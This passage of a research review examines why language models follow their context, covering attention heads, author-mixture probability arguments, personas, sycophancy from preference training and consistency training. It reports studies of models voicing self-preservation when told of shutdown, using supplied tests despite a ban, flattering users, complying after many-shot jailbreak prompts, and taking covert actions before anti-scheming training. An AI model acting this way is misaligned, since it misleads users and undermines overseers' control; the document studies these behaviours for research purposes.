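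Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Some heads were partly both types, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test but kept the strongest heads of the other type. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more for the loss gap that Olsson and colleagues had used. This explains much of the apparent conflict, because copying a sequence and working out a task from examples are different abilities.

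Attention is still just as important, because function-vector heads are attention heads too. But other components contribute to copying too. *Reading Without a Reader* measured copying after removing either the top induction head or the feed-forward network in the same layer. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the feed-forward network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes induction in larger models as more complex but still based on matching repeated sequences.

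### Transformers as "coherence engines"

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make a much broader case against the architecture. They call transformers "coherence engines" because, they argue, the design forces a model to produce text that fits what came before, whether or not it is true. The paper is about hallucination, the production of fluent falsehoods, but its argument would also explain why a model favours its context over what it learned in training.

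One of their examples fits the pattern well. A prompt states that Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo, who lived some 1,900 years after him, and asks how this influenced his philosophy. A model may describe the influence in detail, yet give the correct dates when asked directly when each man lived. (Ackermann and Emanuilov note that current models are less likely to make this particular mistake.)

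They attribute coherence to four mechanisms: autoregression, which is the production of text one token at a time; self-attention; the training objective, which rewards text that resembles human writing; and prompting and fine-tuning, which they think reward complete answers and penalise hesitation. The training objective and fine-tuning are part of training, so they would apply to other architectures too. Autoregression isn't specific to attention either, since recurrent networks and state-space models can also write one token at a time. It also doesn't force a model to make a claim, because "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens too.

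That leaves self-attention. Ackermann and Emanuilov write that each output must cohere with all the other tokens in the context, "producing a weighted sum that suppresses contradiction". But nothing in the formula for attention penalises contradiction. Suppose that one entry in the value vectors records whether the booking stands, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. If a head gives 0.7 of its attention to Alice's request and 0.3 to Bob's cancellation, the result is

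0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

If the proportions are equal, the result is 0, the same as if neither message had mentioned the booking. Opposite values can cancel, which loses information without resolving the conflict. Depending on training, later layers may learn to detect a conflict and respond to it.

One of Ackermann and Emanuilov's own cases is evidence against their claim. They told GPT-4 that a flashlight was in the drawer and the batteries were on the shelf, then asked where the flashlight was. GPT-4 answered that it was on the shelf next to the batteries. They attribute the error to a strong statistical association between flashlights and batteries. If they are right, something GPT-4 learned in training overrode an exact statement in its context, even though attention gave it direct access to that statement. They print only one output for this prompt, and GPT-4 is now an old model,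 but one case can refute a claim that every output must cohere with the whole context.

Ackermann and Emanuilov told each of 12 models that it would be shut down, sometimes after a fictional history of reasoning and sometimes with a reminder that it has no self or goals. The fictional history increased talk of self-preservation in 10 of the models, and the reminder reduced it in most. This shows that models follow the direction of their context, but because all 12 were transformers, the experiment cannot show that attention is the reason. Ackermann and Emanuilov also acknowledge that fine-tuning and safety filters may account for some of the differences between models.

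### Easy, preferred or exclusive

The architectural explanation runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Attention makes the context easy to use.
2. Attention makes models prefer the context to what is in their weights.
3. Attention prevents models from learning general principles.

Induction heads support the claim about ease, and models learn them early. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads only after about 16,000. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that an induction head formed through movement along just three directions in the space of possible weights, though the time this took grew with the square of the context length.

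Self-attention makes earlier text easy for a model to use, but doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Nor does it establish a preference for consistency, because attention can work against copying as well as for it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of words already in the context. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its probability, which makes "war" more likely. The paper estimates that this mechanism accounts for about 77% of the head's effect.

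The balance between copying and suppression can reverse during training while the architecture stays the same. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, but early in training the models favoured the repeated name. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy in choosing between the two names fell as low as 32%, although its general loss was still falling. Later it was right almost every time. Some heads were copying the repeated name before another head had learned to suppress it. When Dahiya and Blondin put the mature version of that head into the early model, the change produced 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement, depending on model size.

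In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text, but for one of them they excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier matching pair. This removed 31.7% of the tokens. The resulting model had fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower. Having fewer tokens in the loss does not by itself explain the drop. After 5,000 steps, a third model that skipped equally many tokens at random scored 93.5% on repetition, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model that skipped the predictable tokens.

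That model could still learn from examples in its prompt. Şahin and colleagues tested it on 34 tasks, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. When none of the examples contained the target answer, it scored 22.1% on average, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. So the strong tendency to copy depended on which predictions the training rewarded. A model could lose much of that tendency while keeping self-attention and still using context in a more abstract way. The main results come from one training run per condition, but a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

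In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) made the context conflict with the weights. They trained small two-layer, attention-only transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two labelled characters and then a third image for the model to label, which always matched one of the two. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either read the label from the context or memorise it.

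To see which the model was doing, the researchers swapped the labels in the test context. For example, if training had always paired one character with 24 and another with 25, the test context paired them the other way round. Given the first character, a model that follows the context outputs 25, and one that follows its weights outputs 24. Early in training, the models mostly followed the context. By the end, they followed their weights and used the context only to determine which labels were available. The second-layer heads barely changed. The first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position, and the second-layer heads that had been used to copy labels from the context were now used to recall them from the weights. The models were tiny and the task was artificial, but attention did not make them prefer the context permanently.

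Other parts of the architecture can affect the preference. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared ordinary transformers with looped ones, which apply the same block of layers several times. On a similar image-labelling task, looped models kept more of their ability to learn from context and memorised fewer labels than an ordinary model of the same depth. Models that began shallow and grew by duplicating layers also favoured the context, though they scored about the same as an ordinary four-layer model. Having fewer independent layers in which to store labels may therefore explain part of the result. Every model used self-attention, so its presence cannot explain the differences between them. Comparisons with state-space and recurrent models could test whether attention strengthens the preference.

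The claim that attention prevents general principles has the least support. An induction head is a general rule stored in the weights, since it continues A B … A with B in any prompt, even if the tokens never occurred together in training. This rule is much simpler than one about who may release someone from a promise, but it shows that a transformer can apply the same procedure in different contexts. Function-vector heads are stronger evidence, because they represent a task in a form that the model can apply to a new case. Some researchers argue more specifically that transformers fail to bind together facts about the same concept, but that claim needs evidence about how models learn and store facts, which studying induction heads does not provide.

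A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. If the context usually contains the answer, copying it lowers the loss and leaves less to gain from storing a general rule in the weights. Kapl and colleagues' looped models fit this account, since they learned more from context and memorised less. But the context also contained every answer when Singh and colleagues trained their models, and those models went on to memorise the labels.

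## The case that next-token training on human text is the cause

Leaving copyable tokens out of the loss weakened a transformer's copying, even though its attention stayed the same. The training explanation goes much further. It holds that a model's output is consistent with its context because a text usually has one author, who is mostly consistent. Its outputs are inconsistent across contexts because the training data comes from a vast number of authors who disagree with each other. On this view, a model without attention would show the same pattern if it learned from the same text.

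### What the loss rewards

The next-token loss never compares predictions across documents, so it does not reward agreement between them. If one writer says it is sometimes acceptable to read a partner's messages and another says it never is, a model that predicts each writer's answer gets a lower loss than one that predicts the same answer for both.

To do this, the model needs clues about who is writing. Write a for the author, c for the context and y for the answer. The correct probability is

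p(y | c) = Σ_a p(a | c) p(y | a, c)

Here p(a | c) is the probability that a text beginning with c is by author a, and p(y | a, c) is the probability that this author continues it with y. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it describes a perfect predictor of text by many authors, however that predictor works internally. "Author" can also stand for any other unstated influence on the text, such as its genre or purpose.

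Now suppose that 60% of authors say "yes" 95% of the time and the other 40% say it 5% of the time. If the context gives no clue about the author, the probability of "yes" is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

Two answers sampled in fresh contexts agree (both "yes" or both "no") with probability 0.59² + 0.41², or 51.6%, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Two answers by one author in one context agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, whichever group the author belongs to.

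A perfect predictor reproduces the second figure by using the first answer as evidence of which group the author belongs to. After a "yes", the probability that the author belongs to the first group rises from 60% to 97%, and the probability of another "yes" rises to 92%. After a "no", the probability of another "no" is 88%. Overall, the two answers match 90.5% of the time.

The framing of a prompt is also evidence about who is writing. If a prompt reads like the start of a text by the second group, reversing the shares to 40% and 60%, the probability of "yes" falls from 59% to 41%. At temperature 0, this shift flips the answer, so repeats of one prompt would always agree and the two framings never would. Trhlik and colleagues' writing tasks may have this effect, because school essays and Reddit posts have different typical authors, while rewording a question gives little evidence about who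 is writing.

These figures assume that an author's answers are independent, so someone who says "yes" 95% of the time is equally likely to say it whatever they said a page earlier. Real writers remember what they have written and avoid contradicting it, which would raise agreement within a context, although some change their minds, which would lower it.

Where people disagree, next-token training favours consistency within a context and works against consistency across contexts. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.95 in every fresh context, its answers across those contexts would agree about 90% of the time, but its average loss on the first answer would be 1.26, compared with 0.68 for a model that gave "yes" the correct probability of 0.59. On the second answer in a text, the average loss is still 0.68 for a model that ignores the first answer, but 0.31 for one that makes the best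 use of it.

In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) argue that next-token training makes models exploit any hint in the prompt that reduces uncertainty about the next token. They gave five models 148 hard programming tasks, with or without the tests that would later check the code. On the first attempt, the models solved 15.5% to 24.4% of the tasks without the tests and 37.2% to 54.7% with all the tests in the prompt. The higher range includes runs in which the prompt forbade the models to use the tests.

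The models clearly used their context, although the ban was also in it. It is less clear that next-token training is responsible. The loss rewards predicting the code a programmer would write next, whether or not that code would pass any tests. Post-training that rewards working code could produce the same behaviour. Ben Sghaier and colleagues compared different prompts but not different training methods.

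### Evidence from models without attention

The same reasoning can explain in-context learning, as Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their account, the model infers a concept rather than an author. A concept is a pattern that runs through a whole document. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On this account, the two examples make it likely that the text is about nationalities.

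More examples make the concept clearer. If each example is half as likely under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples cut the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of 1,024. But prompts join examples in unnatural ways. A real biography would not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still become optimal with enough examples, as long as each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins obscure. The proof assumes that the model fits its training text perfectly and that the right concept appeared in that text.

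They then trained models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and produces a token at each step. The models completed prompts more accurately when the prompts contained more or longer examples. When all the training text came from one concept, extra examples didn't help. In-context learning also failed when the training text moved at random between tokens, and when the examples came from concepts that were not in the training text. In-context learning therefore depended on training with several kinds of document, each of them coherent.

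Some of these models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), recurrent networks that carry a fixed-size state from token to token and have no self-attention. On text with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the LSTM completed 95.8% of prompts correctly, compared with 84.7% for the largest transformer, which had about four times as many parameters. LSTMs resemble hidden Markov models, which may have given them an advantage that they wouldn't have on ordinary language. Even so, their success shows that the task doesn't require self-attention.

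The transformers were not perfect predictors. Reordering the same four examples changed one transformer's accuracy by 10% to 40%. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes several later versions of the theory, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends it from toy problems to large language models. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) proposes a direct check on small problems by computing the exact Bayesian answer and comparing it with a transformer's output.

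A smaller experiment matches the many-authors argument even more closely. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagines an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. A third of the authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by a single author, and trained an LSTM on them without author labels.

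The trained model's articles could contradict each other, but each read like the work of one author. Of the articles, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. Andreas could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When he started the model from the average state for the first kind of author, it wrote that author's statements 89% of the time.

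The articles that fit only the third kind of author show that this training does not always reward consistency. A model gets the lowest loss by being exactly as consistent as the author it is imitating, so this model also learned to imitate the muddled authors.

Like the articles in this encyclopedia, product reviews contradict each other but are usually coherent individually. Andreas describes an LSTM that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single number inside the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive, and fixing that number at an extreme controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

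Larger models also adjust their answers to whoever is supposed to be speaking. A version of GPT-3 continued a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf being dropped in a vacuum. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, Pat predicted that they would fall at the same rate. When it said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, Pat predicted that the ball would fall first, and the model added that this was incorrect. The same model could also contradict itself about its narrator, writing that they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died and then that she always made it for them when they were a child.

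When nearly all authors agree on a question, a model can answer it consistently even if it imitates a different author in each context. If every author names Paris as the capital of France 99% of the time, two answers in fresh contexts will agree about 98% of the time. For such questions, Andreas goes too far in arguing that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the corpus, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any statement. Agreement among authors may also explain why Trhlik and colleagues found that models' choices were steadier on facts than on matters of taste.

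### Characters instead of authors

When a model acts as a chatbot, it predicts the words of a character in a dialogue. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a simulator that maintains many possible characters at once, an idea it takes from the pseudonymous writer Janus. The paper illustrates this with a game of twenty questions in which someone asks the model to think of an object without naming it, asks some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was.

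A human player would have chosen an object at the start. The model only produces replies that fit the earlier ones, and each reply rules out some objects. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues say this is easy to fix by having the model record an object at the start in a monologue the user can't see. That puts the object in the context, so later replies can be consistent with it. Their paper is mainly about models before post-training and doesn't include a measure of how often this behaviour happens.

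Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, have since applied the idea to post-trained assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that models learn to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They do not claim the idea is original, and they credit Andreas, Janus and Shanahan, among others.

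Post-training changes p(a | c), the shares of the different personas, but it need not leave only one. *The Persona Selection Model* explicitly does not claim that the Assistant is a single character who is consistent across contexts. Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the prompt narrows it further. For example, a model that normally refuses harmful requests may comply after a prompt that contains many examples of the Assistant complying. According to Marks and colleagues, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

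The yes-or-no example, in which some personas say "yes" 95% of the time and the rest say it 5% of the time, shows how much the share of each kind of persona could matter.

| Share of personas that favour "yes" | Probability of "yes" | Agreement between fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 51.6% |
| 80% | 77% | 64.6% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 82.8% |
| 100% | 95% | 90.5% |

When only one kind of persona is left, answers in separate contexts agree as often as answers in the same context. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the major developers other than Anthropic put essentially no effort into making the Assistant a coherent character. This is an opinion, but if it is right, many models may be nearer the top of the table than they need to be.

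Transformers seem to represent something like personas. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identifies patterns of activity inside a model that control its character traits, such as a tendency to flatter users or make up facts. Marks and colleagues report that prompts and training data can both shift these patterns.

Other behaviour fits the account less well. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model was trying to combine two conflicting ideas of the Assistant: one that answers "no" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions, and one that is helpful and knowledgeable. This is possible, but an account that can add a persona to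 explain a contradiction within a few lines can explain almost any behaviour.

The promise experiment shows the difficulty. Without a policy in the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped Alice's booking 83% of the time when a colleague directly cancelled it. Suppose that 83% of its personas follow "last speaker wins" and the other 17% follow the rule about promises. This matches the result, but it also implies that if Alice cancels and a bystander then says to book the room anyway, the model should go ahead with the booking 83% of the time. It did so in 8% of runs. Replacing "last speaker wins" with "any cancellation counts" fits much better, but the only reason to choose that rule is that it matches the results. To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to estimate the share of personas following each rule from the training text, or from one set of prompts, and then predict the answers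 to different prompts.

### When training produces a general rule

A model trained this way can still learn a principle. Marks and colleagues point out that a model needs to know how to multiply to predict what follows "What is 347 × 28?" in a worked solution. To rely on memorised answers, it would need to have seen all 81,000 pairs of a three-digit and a two-digit number. Learning the method lowers its loss wherever such a problem appears.

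Multiplication is also a rule that nearly all authors follow. Promises are at least as common in human writing as long multiplication, but authors may disagree about them. Most would probably accept that Alice can cancel her own request, but they may well disagree about whether a colleague can cancel it for her. That would fit GPT-6.1 Sol's behaviour. After Alice or her delegate had cancelled, it never made the booking unless someone else then told it to go ahead, and it rarely did even then. But nobody has counted how writers treat such cases.

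Training can also lead a model to apply a rule in contexts where it has never seen the rule applied. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although they had not trained it on examples of German replies.

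A rule learned this way may still work unevenly. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested five models on 11 tasks and predicted that accuracy would depend on how common the task and the text were, even where only one answer could be right. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't. It translated English into the most common variant of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare variant with 23%.

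The cipher has only one correct decoding, so disagreement between authors can't explain these errors. A perfect predictor would find that decoding however unusual the sentence was, but an imperfect one may fall back on what people usually write. Suppose a model's rough attempt at decoding supports the correct sentence 20 times as strongly as a wrong one. If the two sentences are equally common, the correct one gets a probability of 20/21, or 95%. If the wrong one is 100 times as common, the correct one gets only 20/120, or 17%. The same could happen with other questions people don't disagree about, such as whether A is left of C.

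McCoy and colleagues list three influences on a model: the task it was trained on, the text it was trained on and its architecture. They tested finished models without varying any of these. The results confirm predictions that they derived from next-word training on internet text, but can't separate the effect of the prediction task from that of the text. They also set aside training on instructions, because it is much shorter than pretraining. They claim only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. In most experiments they asked only for an answer, though they say step-by-step reasoning can raise accuracy substantially. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

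### Predicting in a different order

The many-authors formula does not assume that text is read from left to right. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that the probability of a text is the same whatever order one predicts its tokens in. Suppose 2% of two-word texts begin with "Maple" and half of those continue with "Room". The probability of "Maple Room" is then 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01. Working backwards, if 4% of two-word texts end with "Room" and a quarter of those begin with "Maple", the probability is 0.04 × 0.25, also 0.01. The same is true of any fixed shuffle of the positions in a longer text.

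The probability of an answer follows from the probabilities of whole texts, because p(y | c) = p(c, y) / p(c). A right-to-left, masked or diffusion model that learned the correct distribution of texts would therefore also give "yes" a probability of 59% in the earlier example. So the many-authors argument applies to any method that fits the probabilities of text by many authors, not just next-token prediction, and to any architecture.

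Real models only approximate this ideal. To see how closely, Luo and colleagues trained 27 models with the GPT-2 architecture on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. At each of three sizes, they trained three models on the text forwards, three on the text backwards and three on the text in a shuffled order.

The forward and backward models nearly agreed. The researchers measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is lower for better predictions. Across passages, the two kinds of model's perplexities correlated above 0.99. The forward models did slightly better at every size, and the gap grew from 0.19 standard deviations in the smallest models to 0.67 in the largest. Larger models therefore did not come closer to the theoretical equality, at least at these sizes. The shuffled models did far worse, by more than two standard deviations at every size. Forward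 and backward models did not differ significantly on a test of telling real experimental results from altered ones. The researchers could not give this test to the shuffled models.

*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a similar ranking. GPT-2 models learned reversed English almost as well as ordinary English, and shuffled English much less well. Luo and colleagues object that the experiment left out the token that marks the start of a text. Without it, a forward model never has to predict the first word and a backward model never has to predict the last, so their scores cover different words. Correcting this did not change the broad result.

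Luo and colleagues trace the departures from equality to biases in self-attention. Forward and backward models favoured nearby tokens and tokens at the far end of the context, while the shuffled models generally attended less to more distant tokens. But these patterns may accompany the worse predictions without causing them. Shuffling separates words that belong together, which could make text harder to learn for a model of any design. Luo and colleagues also say the structure of the training text contributes to the biases.

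They connect the preference for near and far tokens with an earlier finding that models retrieve information better from the start or end of a context than from the middle. A cancellation policy might then have less effect if it appears halfway through a long chat than at the top. If so, attention would help explain why models sometimes fail to stay consistent with their own context.

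## The case that post-training decides whether models follow principles

The many-authors argument describes a model fresh from pretraining, which few people ever use. GPT-6.1 Sol and its rivals have also gone through post-training, and a third view is that this stage decides whether they follow principles. Attention lets a model use whatever its context contains, and pretraining supplies many rules it could follow, but neither determines which rule it applies or how widely. On this view, if GPT-6.1 Sol lets Bob cancel Alice's room, the reason is something OpenAI rewarded or did not think to train.

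The post-training view would help explain why a reasoning model's earlier mistakes don't lead it to make more, since reasoning models differ from ordinary models mainly in their post-training.

If post-training decides whether models follow principles, two models with the same pretraining should behave differently when their post-training differs. Training on a principle should also change a model's answers in situations unlike the training examples, because if the answers change only in similar situations, the model has just learned more cases.

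### Rewarding agreement with the user

Preference training starts with people comparing answers. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score r. They then train the language model to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, a response y to a prompt x ends up with the probability

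π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

where π₀ is the probability before this training, β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to explain why preference training can make models more sycophantic, or more likely to endorse a user's belief even when it is wrong. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If agreement scores one point higher than correction, training raises agreement to 54% with β at 1 and to 76% with β at 2. If correction scores one point higher instead, agreement falls to 14% with β at 1. The effect is small when the model is already nearly certain. With a one-point advantage for agreement and β at 1, a model that agreed only 1% of the time before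 training would still agree less than 3% of the time afterward.

Any advantage for agreeing with the user comes from the raters. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. The raters may find such responses more supportive or share the user's mistaken beliefs. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, but they haven't tested this.

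The bias follows the user's stance, so a reward model can reward agreement both with a user who supports a policy and with one who opposes it. Training on such a reward makes each answer fit its own context better but makes the answers contradict each other more. Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that, in 48% of cases, models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. A model applying a principle that settled the conflict would give the same verdict to users on either side.

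Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user who is wrong. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with the reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had the higher average score, and less sycophantic on the others.

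The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts, so preference training need not make a model more sycophantic overall. But a model trained this way may correct one user's mistake and endorse another's only because raters happened to prefer different kinds of answer for the two prompts. In an extreme case in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

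### What pretraining had already supplied

Only some sycophancy comes from preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from different stages of training. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured the probability each model gave to each option.

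A model changes its answer only if the suggestion's effect exceeds its confidence in that answer, so the researchers measured the two separately. The gap is the difference in log-probability between the model's own answer and the suggested one, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that gap. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, the gap is log(0.8/0.1), or 2.1, and a push of 1.5 doesn't change the answer. If the probabilities are 60% and 20%, the gap is only 1.1, so the same push makes the suggested answer more likely than the model's own.

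Every pretrained model that Yao and colleagues tested was already swayed by claims in the prompt, and more by a professor's claims than by those of a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers chose ten comparisons between suggestions and checked them on four datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the same suggestion had the larger effect on both the pretrained and released versions. Much of this effect had nothing to do with trust. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes no claim about the answer, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. The kind of copying that induction heads perform could explain this, but the researchers did not look for it inside the models.

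Post-training made the models much more confident, increasing the typical lead of their first-choice answer over the second by a factor of two to twenty. As a result, they changed their answers less often, even though the user's suggestions influenced them at least as much as before. Counting only changed answers would make this higher confidence look like resistance to the user.

The models behaved differently in conversation, when the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The pretrained models mostly kept their answers. The post-trained models gave up more than half of the answers they were least confident in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. When the user's reply named a wrong answer, the post-trained models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

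Llama-3.1 Instruct and Tülu-3 come from the same pretrained model, so the differences between them must come from post-training. When the user named an alternative, Llama-3.1 Instruct gave up nearly all its firmest answers, while Tülu-3 gave up between a third and three quarters, depending on the stage. Tülu-3 gave way most after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, and preference training then reduced the problem. In OLMo-2, another model family, giving way to an objection became more common at each stage.

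Here post-training weakened one kind of within-context consistency. With their first answer still in the context, the pretrained models mostly kept it, while the post-trained models changed it to agree with whoever spoke last. This resembles the rule "last speaker wins", which would also let Bob cancel Alice's room. But the questions had only one correct letter and the models answered without reasoning first, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

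### Teaching a model to ignore a cue

If a model answers well until someone adds a misleading sentence, its own good answer can serve as training data. Consistency training uses this idea in three steps:

1. Give the model a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with two options, and record its answer.
2. Add a cue that ought to make no difference, such as the user saying that they like the wrong option.
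3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the altered prompt.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for language models. A model trained to ignore one kind of misleading cue became less susceptible to eight other kinds absent from the training. This is some evidence that the model learned something broader than the examples. The method uses the model's own answers, so it does not require known correct answers. But it does need a version of the prompt without the cue, which is not always possible. For example, options must be listed in some order, so the method cannot directly remove a preference for the first option.

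Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to Google's Gemma and Gemini models and compared it with a version that works on the model's internal activations. The activation version minimises the squared distance between the model's activations for the altered prompt and the original model's activations for the clean prompt, at the tokens the two prompts share at the end. A preliminary test suggested that this could work. Copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B as it read the altered prompt raised the rate at which it avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%.

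The table gives the share of questions on which each model did not choose the wrong answer that the user suggested.

| Model | Before | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

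Gemini had less room to improve, and the gain from training on activations was within the margin of error. Training on answers lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about a point, while the Gemma models' accuracy did not fall. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of fresh answers of its own, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

All of these gains came from changing weights in the self-attention blocks. The researchers left the feed-forward layers alone to save memory, so the results don't show that attention was the source of the problem. But they show that self-attention with different weights can make a model more consistent across prompts. Training on answers used the ordinary next-token loss, so that loss didn't prevent greater consistency either.

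Training Gemma 3 4B on answers made its answers to the two prompts more alike but moved the activations for those prompts further apart. A model can learn to give matching answers through different internal computations, and those computations may not produce matching answers on a new kind of prompt.

A more basic problem with using this method to teach principles is that it trains a model to ignore a difference, and some differences should change the answer. A model trained to treat every message after Alice's request as a distraction would keep the booking even if Alice cancelled it. Irpan and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when they trained Gemini to refuse harmful requests hidden inside role-play or other disguises. Training on answers reduced the success rate of attacks from one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. But it also reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered,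 from 98.1% to 73.1%, on a set chosen to resemble harmful ones. The researchers expect adding examples of harmless requests would help.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) comes closer to training on a principle. It has a model state the rules it follows, then trains the model so that its stated rules and behaviour agree. The training covered eight of ten categories of request, and agreement also improved in the other two and on principles not used in training. Since training can change the stated rules as well as the behaviour, a model could improve its score by describing bad behaviour accurately.

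### Training on written principles

Developers can instead write down the principles and train the model on them. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, developers give a model a written policy while it generates reasoning and answers, then remove the policy and train the model on the results, so it has to learn to recall the policy and reason from it. A second stage rewards answers that a judge with access to the policy rates highly. In the promise experiment, developers would train GPT-6.1 Sol on examples that reason about who may release a promise, so that it would no longer need the policy in its prompt.

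In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, used this method to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, reports that across 26 evaluations unlike the training data, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards.

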